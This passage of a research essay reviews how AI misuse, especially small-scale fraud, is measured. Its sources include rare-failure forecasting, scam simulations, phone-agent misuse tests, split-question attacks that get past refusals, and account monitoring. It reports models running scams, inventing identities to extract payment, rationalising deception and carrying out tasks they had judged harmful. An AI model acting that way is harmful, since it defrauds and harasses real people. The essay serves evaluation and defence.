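Yu and colleagues calculated the loss per case by averaging the logarithms of the awards, which gives a typical award. But an expected loss requires the ordinary average, which a few very large awards pull up. If the logarithms of the awards follow the bell curve that their figures imply, the ordinary average is about $400,000, and the annual liability rises from $10,000 to nearly $130,000. They say they meant to show a typical case, which is fair, but the difference matters for any harm with rare and very large losses.

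They describe the calculation as an illustration of the structure and encourage others to use their own values. To apply it to fraud, an evaluator would replace the legal award with the victim's loss, and the chance of a lawsuit with the chance that a victim pays. The share of requests that come from fraudsters would be at least as much of a guess as the copyright share.

Some researchers doubt that such calculations suit AI. Yu and colleagues cite Dobbe, who argues that AI failures arise from complex interactions between people, institutions and software, so estimates built from the failure rates of parts may give false assurance. Yu and colleagues reply that nuclear power and aviation have the same difficulty, and that engineers there still use rough estimates to see which risks dominate, then add safety margins. That seems right as long as people use the estimate to compare orders of magnitude.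 A developer that quoted the $10,000 figure as its actual liability would be misusing it.

### Failures too rare to appear in a test

All of these formulas need a failure rate, and an ordinary test can't measure a very small one. Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer once in a million requests. A test of 10,000 independent requests has a 1 − 0.999999^10,000, or about 1%, chance of catching at least one. Yet a service that handles a billion requests would produce about 1,000 such answers on average.

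Finding no failures in 10,000 tests shows, with 95% confidence, only that the true rate is below about 3 in 10,000. That still allows up to 300,000 failures in a billion requests. An evaluator would need about 3 million tests to have a 95% chance of seeing a one-in-a-million failure even once.

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) gives a way to estimate such risks from a much smaller test. A chatbot's answers vary, so a request that it refuses once may succeed on the fiftieth attempt. Jones and colleagues call the chance that a given request produces the harmful behaviour that request's elicitation probability. They measure this for every request in the test and use the ten highest values to work out how the highest value grows as the number of requests increases.

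They found that if p is the elicitation probability of the riskiest request, −log p tends to shrink by a constant factor each time the number of requests grows tenfold. For example, suppose the riskiest request in a set of 100 works once in 10,000 attempts, and the riskiest in a set of 1,000 works once in 1,000. Then −log p falls by a quarter, from 9.2 to 6.9. Two more tenfold increases would bring it to 3.9, so the evaluator can predict, without sending 100,000 requests, that the riskiest of them should work about 2% of the time.

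Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 10 dangerous chemicals and 9 biological substances. They had a model write 100,000 requests for each substance so they could compare forecasts with results. When they used 900 requests to forecast the risk at 90,000, 86% of the misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true figure. Across all their forecasts of the riskiest request, 72% were that close, but the average error was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been badly wrong. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical method.

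For most of these experiments, Jones and colleagues measured the chance that the model would produce one particular sentence or keyword. This takes little compute, but it misses the many other ways of giving the same instructions. In a smaller experiment that sampled whole answers, the method predicted whether any request would work more than half the time, and 75% of these predictions were correct. They never forecast more than three orders of magnitude ahead, and they assumed that people would send the same kinds of requests after release as in the test, although real offenders change their requests when the old ones stop working.

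In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) set out to measure the elicitation probability. They first sent the same 313 harmful requests repeatedly to five small open models, without jailbreaks. One request asked how to write an email that tricks people into revealing their banking details. When Llama 3.1 8B answered each request once, with randomness turned off, 1.6% of the requests produced harmful content. After 10,000 answers to each, 74.0% had done so at least once. For Microsoft's Phi-4, the share rose from 1.0% to 27.1%.

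Generating 10,000 answers to every request takes a lot of computation, so Angell and colleagues use importance sampling. They alter the model's internal calculations to make an unsafe version that gives harmful answers much more often. They sample from the unsafe version, then reduce the weight of each answer according to how much less likely the original model is to give it.

Suppose the unsafe version gives 50 harmful answers in 500 attempts, and the original model was 1,000 times less likely to give each of them. Each harmful answer then counts as a thousandth, so the original model's estimated rate of harmful answers is 50 × 0.001 ÷ 500, or 1 in 10,000. At that rate, 500 ordinary samples from the original model would have a 95% chance of containing no harmful answers. Angell and colleagues matched the results of ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

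They also found that small changes in wording can greatly affect how likely a model is to give a harmful answer. Grok-3, a model from xAI, wrote 25 harmless-looking rewordings of each of 309 of the requests. One request asked how to make someone feel inferior because of their gender. Phi-4's estimated probability of giving a harmful answer was 5 in a trillion for the original and 1.5 in 1,000 for the riskiest rewording, which asked for ways to belittle someone based on their gender. A harassment test with only the original wording would have missed a failure that could be fairly common in real use.

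The method requires access to the model's weights, so outside evaluators can't apply it to closed models such as ChatGPT or Claude without the developer's help. Angell and colleagues tested only single requests, and only models that answer without a separate reasoning stage. They also used an AI judge to decide which answers were harmful, and any mistakes it made would carry over into the estimates.

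Both methods matter more for catastrophic misuse than for most everyday misuse. If one complete answer could help someone kill thousands of people, the evaluator needs to know about the worst request in a billion. For fraud, the total harm depends on the average failure rate over many requests, which a modest test can measure well enough. If a model helps with 5% of fraud requests, a test of 1,000 independent requests will usually give an estimate between about 3.6% and 6.4%. It is harder to write realistic fraud requests and to find out how many people send them.

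### Whether expected harm favours catastrophe

Yu and colleagues acknowledge that a frequent minor harm may matter less than a rare catastrophe, though people who want more testing of everyday misuse sometimes cite its frequency.

An invented example shows how the numbers work. Suppose AI systems cause two million extra frauds a year, with an average loss of $1,000. The expected harm is $2 billion a year. Suppose AI also raises the yearly probability of a biological attack that would kill 10 million people. If each death counts as a loss of $10 million, the attack would do $100 trillion of harm. What matters is how much AI adds to its probability:

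| Added probability per year | Expected harm per year | Compared with the frauds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | $100 billion | 50 times as much |
| 1 in 50,000 | $2 billion | The same |
| 1 in 1 million | $100 million | One twentieth |

The method does not inherently favour low-level harms. If the attack has a one in 1,000 chance of happening, its expected harm far outweighs that of all two million frauds, and a developer that wanted to minimise expected harm would have good reason to think about pandemics first. If the chance is one in a million, the frauds matter more.

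One reply is that nobody knows which row of the table is right. There is no record of AI-assisted pandemics from which to calculate a rate, and estimates can differ by several orders of magnitude. Yu and colleagues cite a published risk scale with likelihood levels from one in 10 to one in a trillion. Two people who put the added probability at one in 1,000 and one in a million can reach opposite conclusions even if both do the same arithmetic correctly.

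This uncertainty doesn't necessarily strengthen the case for testing fraud. Suppose an evaluator thinks that estimates of one in 1,000 and one in a million are equally likely to be right. Their average is about one in 2,000, which gives an expected harm of $50 billion, still 25 times that of the frauds. When estimates span several orders of magnitude, the highest one largely determines the average. Uncertainty is therefore a reason to take the catastrophe seriously, but it also means that one person's most pessimistic guess can determine the result of the comparison. The number of frauds that AI adds is uncertain too, though probably less so, because fraud happens often enough to study.

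Another reply is that money is a poor common unit. The example's result depends partly on pricing a death at $10 million. At $1 million, the two harms would be equal at an added probability of one in 5,000 instead of one in 50,000. A sexual deepfake may cost its victim no money, so a calculation in dollars could value the harm at nothing. Losing $5,000 also does more damage to someone with $6,000 in savings than to someone with $600,000. People who care about future generations would give catastrophe more weight, since a large enough one could prevent many future people from being born.

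An evaluator can partly address the problem of comparing different kinds of harm by keeping separate totals for deaths, money lost and people sexually humiliated, then combining them in several ways. If catastrophic misuse ranks first every time, the choice of unit hardly matters. If the ranking changes, the evaluator should publish the value judgement that changes it so that others can dispute it.

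The most useful reply, at least for someone with a test budget, is that misuses should be compared by how much harm one more test would prevent, rather than by total expected harm. That depends on the chance that the test finds a weakness nobody would otherwise have found, and on how much harm fixing it would prevent.

Suppose a developer with $100,000 left to spend has already run thousands of biology tests but has never tested a fraud that extends over several conversations. More biology tests have a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding a new weakness, and fixing it would cut the $50 billion of expected harm from biological misuse by 1%, or $500 million. The expected benefit is $50,000. Fraud tests have a 50% chance of finding a weakness, and fixing it would prevent 0.1% of the $2 billion in expected fraud losses, or $2 million. The expected benefit is $1 million, so the fraud tests are 20 times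 as valuable even though fraud does far less expected harm.

The answer reverses if the biology tests have a 1 in 100 chance of finding something, because they would then be worth $5 million. Tests for a neglected kind of catastrophe, such as the chemical attacks that Hersman and Nelson say companies test for too little, could well have that high a chance. Extra tests are probably most valuable where a developer has done the least testing, which may be on everyday harms or on overlooked severe ones.

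A test also prevents harm only if someone acts on the result, and developers have not committed in advance to act on a bad fraud result. If there is only a one in ten chance that the developer in the example will fix the weakness, the fraud tests are worth $100,000 instead of $1 million, which is no more than they cost.

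## Designing tests for small misuses repeated many times

An extra fraud test is worth running only if it can detect what a fraudster gains from a model. Most safeguard tests instead check whether the answer to a single request contains anything dangerous, such as a step in making a nerve agent. This works well when the offender lacks knowledge.

A romance scammer with 400 correspondents lacks the time and language skills to write to them all himself. He needs affectionate letters, translations, and a list of who has replied, promised money, or paid. Thousands of honest people ask chatbots for the same things every day. The harm comes from his purpose and the number of people he writes to, and neither is visible in any single answer.

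Real scam operations use AI in much this way. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025) draws on interviews with 145 people who had worked in romance scams in Southeast Asia, many of them trafficked and forced to take part. From late 2024 the interviews also covered AI, and all 34 people interviewed in that period reported using ChatGPT in their daily work. They mainly used it to polish the tone of messages, translate them, and draft replies from the chat history.

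Gressel and colleagues also ran romance-scam conversations through three popular safety filters. The filters flagged none of them, probably because the conversations look harmless.

### Requests, conversations, accounts and campaigns

An evaluator can score a single answer or something larger. The choice determines which misuses the test can detect.

| Unit of the test | What it can detect | What it misses |
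|---|---|---|
| Request | Openly criminal requests and answers that are harmful in themselves | A purpose that only the context reveals |
| Conversation | Gradual manipulation, and whether the other person ends up losing money | A project spread over several sessions |
| Account | Split misuse, and the same act repeated many times | Offenders with several accounts, and models that people run on their own computers |
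| Campaign | Total cost, speed and number of victims, whatever tools the offender uses | Little in principle, but the test is expensive and depends on assumptions about victims |

In the romance scam, a request-level test would cover only a polite reminder about a bank transfer, which is unobjectionable on its own. A test of whole conversations might catch the point where the story about a sick daughter leads to a request for money. An account-level test could reveal that 60 people are being asked to pay for the same sick daughter. Only a campaign-level test would show that the man used to manage 20 correspondents and now manages 400.

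Larger units of testing, such as a simulated campaign, are for misuse in which every step could be innocent. They are not needed to find out whether a model gives out a recipe for a nerve agent, because a request-level test will show that quickly and with little effort.

### Why a lower cost can matter more than a new skill

Suppose it costs a fraudster $2 to reach one target, counting wages, software and accounts. One target in 1,000 pays, and each payer loses $500. His profit per target is

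(chance of payment × amount paid) − cost per target

or $0.50 − $2, a loss of $1.50. If he contacts 10,000 people he spends $20,000 and takes $5,000, so he soon gives up.

Now a chatbot writes the messages, and the cost falls to $0.05 each. The scammer spends $500 to send 10,000 messages, takes the same $5,000, and makes $4,500. Ten of every 10,000 recipients now lose $500 each to a scam that would not otherwise have been worth running, even though the messages are no more persuasive than before and the scammer has learned nothing from the model.

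This scam breaks even at a cost of $0.50 per target, so cutting the cost from $2 to $0.60 would leave it unprofitable, while cutting it to $0.40 would make it profitable. Cheaper contact also lets the fraudster write to people who are much less likely to believe him, because at $0.05 per target he needs only one person in 10,000 to pay, compared with one in 250 at $2.

A test of this kind of misuse should therefore report four things:

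- **Cost per target.** This should include failed attempts and the offender's own time. It also shows what a refusal is worth. If a model refuses nine requests in ten but each attempt costs one cent, a persistent offender pays about ten cents per answer, which may not stop him unless the developer also closes his account.
- **Speed.** At 200 targets a day, the scam in the example takes $100 a day from victims. At 8,000 a day it takes $4,000.
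- **Success rate.** This is the share of targets who do what the offender wants, which is different from the share of requests the model answers.
- **Languages covered.** Each new language adds people to contact. The evaluator should report the other three measures separately for each one, since a model may refuse more often or write less convincingly in Indonesian than in English.

### Whether offenders would use it

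A low cost in a test doesn't prove that offenders will adopt a tool. Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025) argue in *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* that most cyber tests measure only whether a model can do a task. A risk assessment also covers how often offenders will use that ability and how much harm will follow.

They say adoption is likely when a method lowers costs, increases scale, is easy for people with little skill to use, and has a better chance of getting past defences. The harm then depends on who the offenders are, whether the method is new, and whether it brings in people who could not have committed the offence before. They also want tests to include economic measures, as the example above does.

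Phishing emails show why Lukošiūtė and Swanda separate ability from adoption. A chatbot that writes such emails seems to meet all four conditions. Yet they report that the FBI's complaint centre saw no notable rise in phishing in 2023, the first full year after ChatGPT appeared. An industry group recorded a sharp fall in phishing that spring and attributed it to the closure of a service that gave away free web addresses. If so, phishing was probably limited by the supply of addresses, and making the emails easier to write would not have helped phishers much.

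By contrast, *Small models, big threats* (Puri, 2026) cites a 1,265% increase in phishing between October 2022 and September 2023, reported by the security company SlashNext. We can't tell from either figure how much phishing grew, because the FBI counts complaints from victims, while a security company counts what its own products detect and has a commercial interest in the threat. We also can't tell how many of the emails an AI wrote.

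Lukošiūtė and Swanda also mention researcher Cormac Herley's argument that some scammers make their emails implausible on purpose, so that only very trusting people reply and the scammers don't waste hours on people who will never pay. If he is right, a test that rewards fluent, believable emails would measure the wrong thing. But if a model holds the conversations for a few cents each, scammers have less need to filter out unlikely victims, and fluent emails may become the better choice.

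Insiders interviewed by Gressel and colleagues said that trafficked workers were still cheaper than paying for a model through its API, which is another reason for slow adoption. They had therefore heard of no operation that had fully automated the weeks of trust-building. But model prices have been falling, and an evaluator who records the cost per target can tell when automation is likely to become cheaper than trafficked labor.

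Puri tried to estimate how much computing power such campaigns need. He broke historical cases, including a disinformation campaign around the Brexit referendum and a business email scam, into the texts, images or recordings each would require. He then measured how much computation a chip does to produce one of each, and ran simulations that varied uncertain details such as the length of a message. Ten V100 chips, an old type of data-centre processor, would provide more computing power than his upper estimate for any of the campaigns. He puts their price on eBay at a few thousand dollars.

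He assumed models with fewer than 30 billion parameters, which are small by current standards, and he concedes that nobody has fully proved that models of this size could carry out the campaigns successfully. His estimates cover only computing, and leave out other needs such as social media accounts and ways to move money. The estimates are good evidence that computing power does not limit these campaigns.

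Puri also measured several legitimate uses of AI, including protein research and call-centre transcription, and all of them needed more computing power than any of the harmful campaigns. Tightening restrictions on access to chips would therefore stop the research before it stopped the scams.

### A scam with models on both sides

*I Do Intend to Deliver* (Squire, 2026), a study for the security company F-Secure, tested whole conversations and scored them by what happened to the victim's money. The conversations involved a scam common on sites such as Facebook Marketplace. A seller offers free patio furniture, asks for a delivery fee in advance, and never delivers.

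Squire told ten models to play the seller, with a plain description of the task and no jailbreak. The same model also played the buyer, as one of four characters who ranged from credulous to guarded. Each model had 30 conversations with each character, for a total of 1,200 across the ten models. The buyer paid in advance in 737 of them (61%), usually by the third turn. Two people checked samples of the automatic labels. One of them coded 100 conversations without seeing the labels and agreed with the labeled outcome in 92%.

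Results from six of the ten models show that a refusal rate predicts the outcome poorly. Each row covers 120 conversations, and in the rest of them the buyer left or nothing was settled.

| Model | Refused or warned the buyer | Buyer paid in advance | Seller agreed to payment on delivery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.7 | 120 | 0 | 0 |
| Muse Spark | 55 | 58 | 1 |
| Kimi K3 | 13 | 99 | 4 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 7 | 25 | 88 |
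| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0 | 78 | 41 |
| GLM-5.3 | 0 | 102 | 10 |

Kimi K3 looks safer than Claude Opus 5.5 if they are judged by refusals and warnings, but it did about four times as much financial harm to the buyer. Opus mostly kept acting as the seller but let the buyer pay on delivery of the furniture, which removes the fraud.

That response is also good because it works for honest sellers. The instructions never said that the furniture didn't exist, so an honest seller could have written something very similar. A refusal would annoy him, whereas payment on delivery barely inconveniences him and leaves a dishonest seller with nothing. Squire didn't include an openly honest seller for comparison. A future test should, because otherwise a model could score well by refusing to help anyone sell furniture.

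Most buyers were easy to persuade. Those who disliked paying in advance but would accept some reassurance paid in 92% of the conversations in which the seller went along with the scam. The guarded buyers, who wanted proof that the seller was a real person they could find again, paid in only 21%. Some models got money from them by inventing a name or telephone number.

Recognising the scam didn't always stop a model. In 472 conversations, the seller's messages or recorded reasoning treated the exchange as a possible scam, and in 133 of these the buyer still paid. In one, Claude Sonnet 5.5 reasoned that the arrangement was legitimate because "I do intend to deliver", although there was no furniture and the model had no way to deliver any.

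The 61% does not indicate how often people would pay. Squire used models playing interested buyers in an openly simulated sale. Because each model played both parts, a high figure could reflect a persuasive seller or a gullible buyer. The study also covers only one scam, in English, in one city.

The cost figure is more useful. Running both sides of all 1,200 conversations cost $18.12, or about 1.5 cents each. If each real victim paid only the smaller fee of $35, the scam would cover the cost of the model as long as one buyer in about 2,300 paid. Even if real buyers were a thousand times harder to persuade than the simulated ones, the fees would still exceed that cost. The fraudster would also need listings, accounts that the site doesn't delete, and a way to collect the money, so those are probably his main expenses now.

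This was a conversation of a few messages. A romance scam can last for months, and the model has to process the growing history each time it replies, so this doesn't contradict the scam workers who found models too expensive.

Squire also reviews earlier tests, which show that developers have not completely ignored fraud. OpenAI has reported results in its system cards from MakeMePay, which measures how well a model told to play a con artist can persuade another model to give it money. Squire's test instead measures whether a model will run an ordinary scam when nobody calls it one.

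### Agents that act as well as write

An offender using a model that only writes text must copy and send each message. An agent that operates a phone removes that work, because it reads the screen of a real phone and taps and types as a person would. *It Lied to a Doctor to Buy Poison Ingredients* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested such agents on misuse that is mostly small in scale.

They started from officially disclosed cases and six laws and regulations, and wrote 144 tasks based on real violations. Harassment made up 38% of these and fraud 11.5%. With a language model's help, they then produced 1,381 versions of the tasks for 27 everyday apps. They used three tests:

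1. They gave an agent each of the 1,381 instructions on the phone's home screen and recorded whether it refused at once.
2. They took the agent through recorded screenshots of 144 tasks and checked each step against the correct one.
3. They let five agents attempt 50 tasks on a real phone. A person approved every step and blocked the last harmful one, such as pressing "send".

The third test produced these results, with average times and costs from the wider evaluation:

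| Agent's model | Tasks completed, out of 50 | Tasks refused | Seconds per task | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoGLM-Phone | 48 | 0 | 89 | Negligible |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 43 | 7 | 320 | $0.215 |
| Seed 2.0 Pro | 39 | 10 | 272 | $0.0375 |
| GUI-Owl 1.5 8B | 39 | 0 | 58 | Negligible |
| GPT-5.4 | 3 | 38 | 204 | $0.121 |
| Human | – | – | 78 | – |

The average completion rate was 68.8%, but GPT-5.4's rate was so different from the others that the average isn't representative of any model. The human figure comes from the researchers, who did the 50 tasks themselves. Only GUI-Owl, a small open model that runs on a single consumer graphics card, was faster than the researchers.

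The commercial agents were three to four times slower than a person and not obviously cheaper. Someone paid $5 an hour would cost about 11 cents for a 78-second task, half the price of using Gemini 3.1 Pro. Slowness matters less if an offender runs many agents at once, though each would need its own phone and account.

On the first test, two of the commercial agents refused fraud tasks much less often than harassment tasks. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 7.2% of harassment tasks but only 1.4% of fraud tasks, and Seed 2.0 Pro refused 11.5% and 2.8%. GPT-5.4 refused 41.7% of fraud tasks, while the small open models refused nothing in either category. The two agents probably refused fraud less often because an insult is visible in the instruction, whereas many of the fraud tasks amounted to sending a message or posting a contact address. These actions are also easy to do on a phone, and fraud had the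 highest completion rate on the second test for almost every agent.

A model's judgment of a task was a poor guide to what it would do. Qwen3.5-Plus called 93.1% of the 144 tasks harmful when asked to judge them, but when given tasks of the same kinds to carry out, it refused 2.2% at the first step. Evaluators who want to know how an agent behaves therefore need to test it by having it carry out tasks.

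Sun and colleagues also included acts that are harmful only when repeated, such as reporting a rival's posts in bulk. A single request of this kind has no correct answer, because people are supposed to report posts that break the rules, so the test has to count how often the agent repeats the act. But for bulk tasks, they scored a run as successful once the agent had completed two relevant actions, and two reports are too few to make a campaign.

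They conclude that small open agents may already meet the practical conditions for automated misuse at scale. Their results show that the individual acts are cheap and quick to automate, but not that an agent could send 400 messages without losing track of the task or being stopped by the app's spam controls. Nobody received the messages, so the results also don't measure how often they would succeed with victims. A longer test on an imitation app could safely check whether an agent can send that many messages.

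The legal definition of misuse also limits how far the totals apply outside China. The tasks include posts that argue against marriage or flaunt wealth, which would be lawful in many countries. Evaluators elsewhere should use the results for fraud and harassment and leave out the combined score.

### Studies with human participants

Tests with simulated victims can't show how much a model adds to what a person could already do. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, argue that developers should make uplift studies with human participants a standard part of safety testing. They recommend three conditions: people working with ordinary tools such as web search, the AI system working alone, and people working with the AI system. Their main measure is

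uplift ratio = performance with AI ÷ performance without AI

A ratio of 1 means the system made no difference. The AI-only condition shows whether the person contributed anything or just passed on the model's work. This is particularly relevant to fraud, because a scam that needs no human worker can grow much faster.

The ratio depends on which performance the evaluator measures. Suppose a fraudster handles 20 conversations a day without a chatbot and 200 with one, and the same share of people pay in both cases. The uplift is 1 for persuasion and 10 for volume. An evaluator who tested only whether AI-written messages were more convincing would report no effect.

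Vaccaro and colleagues want studies with enough participants to have a 95% chance of detecting the smallest effect that matters for safety, such as a fivefold uplift. A fivefold threshold could be too high for fraud. In the invented scam, cutting the cost from $2 to $0.44 is only a 4.5-fold improvement, yet it turns a loss into a profit. The evaluator should work out the break-even point first and use it to choose the sample size.

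They also suggest treating an infinite ratio, where people could do nothing without AI, as a sign of a new capability that needs the closest scrutiny. A man who speaks no Indonesian would produce an infinite ratio if the comparison group had no translation software. The recommended design requires free translation tools in that group, which would make his uplift smaller and more realistic.

Vaccaro and colleagues accept that nobody can run such studies on real crimes, so participants need safe tasks that predict performance on the dangerous ones. For weapons, the task itself could be dangerous. For fraud, the writing is harmless enough, but the outcome depends on a victim believing a lie. People who know they are in a fraud experiment will be suspicious, but hiding this from them means deceiving them without their consent.

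Gressel and colleagues show how closely researchers can imitate a real scam. They told volunteers that the study was about how people form relationships online, and that they would chat with two people for a week. One partner was a person and the other was an AI agent built from Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o. Both partners followed a plan based on real scammers' manuals, but kept the conversations platonic. Of the 32 volunteers who enrolled, 22 finished.

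On the seventh day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app. The AI agent persuaded about ten people (46%) and the human partners about four (18%). The volunteers also gave the AI agent higher scores for trust, a difference that would arise by chance less than 1% of the time if volunteers trusted both equally.

The difference in compliance is striking, but only six people account for it. The human partners were university staff with six hours of training, and experienced scammers might have done better. The two partners also recommended different apps, a puzzle game and a productivity tool, so some volunteers may have preferred one of the apps.

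An ethics board approved the deception because the study could not have worked without it and the risks were no greater than those of ordinary online chat. The researchers screened out people in severe distress, banned links and calls, and read the conversations twice a day. At the end, they told the volunteers the truth and gave them the option of having their data deleted.

These protections were necessary, but they limit what the study can show about fraud. Nobody lost money, and installing a free app is a much smaller step than sending $5,000. The screening may also have kept out some of the lonely people who reply eagerly, whom scammers look for. On the other hand, the volunteers had signed up to get to know strangers, unlike most people who receive an unexpected message.

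Short phishing tests have a milder version of the problem because the deception can end when the target clicks. Puri cites research in which Claude 3.5 wrote targeted phishing emails as persuasive as those of human experts. However, a click may not lead to a loss, and equal persuasiveness doesn't establish the cost per email.

An evaluator can combine the methods, since each provides a figure that the others can't. Using simulated victims makes it practical to compare dozens of models and languages. Human studies can then check a few of those results with a harmless request, and evaluators can use police records to estimate how much victims lose. The final estimate will have a wide margin of error because it multiplies uncertain figures from different settings.

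### Measuring split misuse

The studies described so far deal with one task or conversation at a time. *Benchmarks for Stateful Defenses*, a method for building tests, deals with projects that an offender divides into harmless-looking parts. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025), who describe it in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, imagine an attacker with two models. One is weak but will answer anything, and the other is strong but refuses harmful requests. They define the attacker's gain on a set of tasks as

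uplift = success rate with the strong model's help − success rate with the weak model alone

This works only if the questions are too hard for the weak model and the strong model refuses them when asked directly. Brown and colleagues generated 4,800 candidate questions and kept a question only if several capable models agreed on the answer, a safety-trained model refused it, and weak models usually got it wrong. Only 50 biology questions remained, along with some on cybersecurity.

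On the biology set, Claude 3.5 Sonnet correctly answered 3% of the direct questions, mainly because it refused. When the attacker split the questions, the success rate rose to about 42%. For GPT-5, it rose from about 1% to 45%. The increase was much smaller for models that seldom refused direct questions, such as o3-mini, which went from 78% to 82%. A low score on direct questions is therefore weak evidence that a model is safe against an attacker who splits them.

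Programs that examine one request at a time were much worse at recognising the parts of a project split across several requests than at recognising jailbreaks. Brown and colleagues propose "stateful" defences, which record a user's requests and the answers and judge them together. They call the results promising.

The uplift measure would fail for most everyday misuse. A weak model can already write an affectionate letter, so its success rate would be close to 100% and the uplift close to zero, however many people the letters deceived. The selection rules would also exclude every romance-scam request, because a weak model can fulfil it and a strong model doesn't refuse it.

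An evaluator could create several hundred artificial account histories, each covering a few weeks. Some would contain a scam spread over many requests, and the others would contain similar but innocent work, such as a translator's letters or a charity's appeals. The test would measure what share of the scams a defence found, how many messages the offender had sent by then, and how many innocent accounts it flagged. The number of messages matters because a defence prevents very little harm if it finds scams only after the victims have paid.

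### What it costs to monitor accounts

If a developer has to examine whole accounts to find this misuse, it has to examine innocent ones too. Almost everything a fraudster asks for also has legitimate uses. A father may really need to translate a message about a sick daughter, and a small business may send the same payment reminder to 400 customers.

False alarms quickly outnumber real cases when misuse is rare. Sun and colleagues used a small model to screen instructions to phone agents. It caught all 144 misuse tasks but also flagged 16 of 144 harmless ones (11.1%). Suppose one task in 1,000 on a real service is misuse. At the same rates, a screen of a million tasks would catch all 1,000 cases of misuse and flag about 111,000 harmless tasks, so more than 99% of its alarms would be false.

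Judging whole accounts instead of single tasks can make false alarms more or less of a problem, depending on how many alarms the developer requires before it acts. If each harmless task has an independent 11.1% chance of a false alarm, a developer that suspended accounts after one alarm would suspend about 90% of innocent users within 20 tasks. If it required at least ten alarms in those 20 tasks, it would suspend about one innocent user in 55,000.

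A screen's errors on one user's requests aren't independent, though. If it wrongly flags a love letter that a translator submits as a scam, it will probably flag the next one too. Combining many requests averages out random errors but does little for people whose honest work resembles fraud, and they are the most likely to lose their accounts. A test needs many such people among its innocent users, or it will underestimate the false-alarm rate.

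Monitoring also puts every user's privacy at risk, even if nobody ever suspects them, and false-alarm figures don't include this risk. To recognise a scam that takes eight weeks, a developer has to keep some record of what every user wrote during those weeks. People tell chatbots about their illnesses, marriages and debts, and the records could leak, or employees, courts or governments could read them.

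An evaluator can help a developer keep less user data. It can test the same set of account histories with one day of records, then a week, then eight weeks. If a week of records is enough to find nearly all the scams that eight weeks would, there is little reason to keep the rest. The evaluator can also test whether brief summaries work as well as full conversations, and report how many innocent people's messages an employee would have to read for each fraudster found.

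Even perfect monitoring by AI providers would miss someone who runs an open model such as GUI-Owl on his own graphics card. Only the companies that carry his messages and his victims' money could notice him.

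## Choosing red-teamers who find harms missing from the list

An evaluator can design a test only for a misuse that someone has thought of. Suppose a man uses a chatbot to write complaints about his former wife to her employer, her landlord and her children's school. Each letter is polite and plausible, but together they could get her fired and evicted. If the evaluator's list of harms includes threats and insults but nothing like this, the model could pass every harassment test and still write all the letters.

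Red-teamers can look for every way to make the model help with each harm on an existing list, or they can add harms to the list. Someone very good at the first job may be no use for the second.

### Why automation does better at searching

A program is good at testing a model for a fixed list of harms because it has a clear goal and can score its progress. It sends a request, a second model rates the answer, and the program rewrites the request and tries again, thousands of times if necessary. *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (2025) compares automated and manual attempts at the same challenges and reports higher success rates for automation on most of them. Automation did best at systematic exploration and pattern matching, while people sometimes did better when a challenge required creative reasoning.

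But someone had set the goal of each challenge in advance, and nobody could earn points for noticing that a challenge was missing. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (Gaikwad, 2026) proposes separate measures for how efficiently testers search a stated set of harms and how quickly they find kinds of harm that nobody has catalogued. A program that discovers 10,000 ways to get a threatening message out of a model would score very well on the first measure and zero on the second.

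Gaikwad also argues that automated methods can't tell that a list is missing an entry. This is true of programs that only rewrite the requests they start with, but it seems too strong for AI in general. A language model can suggest new kinds of misuse by drawing on the large amount of published material on fraud and abuse. Its suggestions will probably be weakest on harms that few people have written about, such as those known mainly to victims and the people who help them. A fair test would compare an automated attacker working from an English-centred list with evaluators who know other settings well. Gaikwad says the result of such a comparison could refute the argument, but did not run one.

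When a program searches for harms, a person has usually decided what it should look for. In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods, then measured how much the instructions matter. They wrote 45 versions of five real sets of instructions, varying the kind of harm (physical, psychological or to a person's autonomy) and how precisely the instructions named it. An AI attacker followed each version against five open models, making 22,500 attacks in total.

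The choice of harm typically changed the odds of a successful attack by a factor of 1.24, compared with 1.31 for the choice of model. Both figures are rough because they come from only three kinds of harm and five models. Against one well-guarded model, attacks aimed at physical harm in general succeeded 13.9% of the time, compared with only 5.3% for attacks aimed at one specific, very dangerous task. A developer could therefore make the same model look safer by giving its red-teamers narrower instructions. Feffer and colleagues conclude that an exercise "cannot certify the absence of harms it never prescribed", and want developers to publish the instructions with the results.

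### The precedent of cash-machine fraud

Experts can agree on a list of threats and still miss most of what goes wrong. Ross Anderson's 1993 paper *Why Cryptosystems Fail* examined how people had stolen from cash machines. The machines' designers had borrowed their ideas about threats from the military and expected criminals with the skills of a government intelligence agency. Most of the real frauds exploited faulty implementation and poor management. A later version of the paper lists program errors, cards stolen in the post, and theft by bank staff as the three main causes of withdrawals that customers denied making. Of the hundreds of documented security failures, only two involved technically skilled attacks.

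These losses were a distributed harm. In *Why Cryptosystems Still Fail*, Anderson (2015) recalled being an expert witness when 2,000 people sued 13 banks for £2 million, or about £1,000 each. British banks had told complaining customers that they were lying or mistaken, or that friends or relatives had robbed them. Most disputed withdrawals took place near the customer's home or work, which the banks took as evidence of carelessness, but thefts by local branch staff would produce the same pattern.

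The case shows that a whole industry can share a wrong idea of the threat for years, even when its mathematics is sound, but not that AI developers have made the same mistake. Anderson counted frauds rather than the money lost, and there is a limit to how much anyone can steal from cash machines. He advised designers to study likely failures rather than merely possible ones, which is good advice for a bank but not for rare catastrophes such as engineered pandemics. He also warned that threats can change suddenly. In many countries, organised criminals ignored cash machines for years, and losses rose dramatically once they took an interest.

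Gaikwad uses the case to argue for evaluators from outside the developers' own community. However, Anderson was not much of an outsider, since he had designed cryptographic equipment for the financial sector in the 1980s. His advantage was the evidence he gathered by reading victims' statements and interviewing former bank employees and criminals. This suggests that red-teamers' knowledge of real cases may matter more for finding missing harms than whether they come from outside the field.

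### A test in six languages

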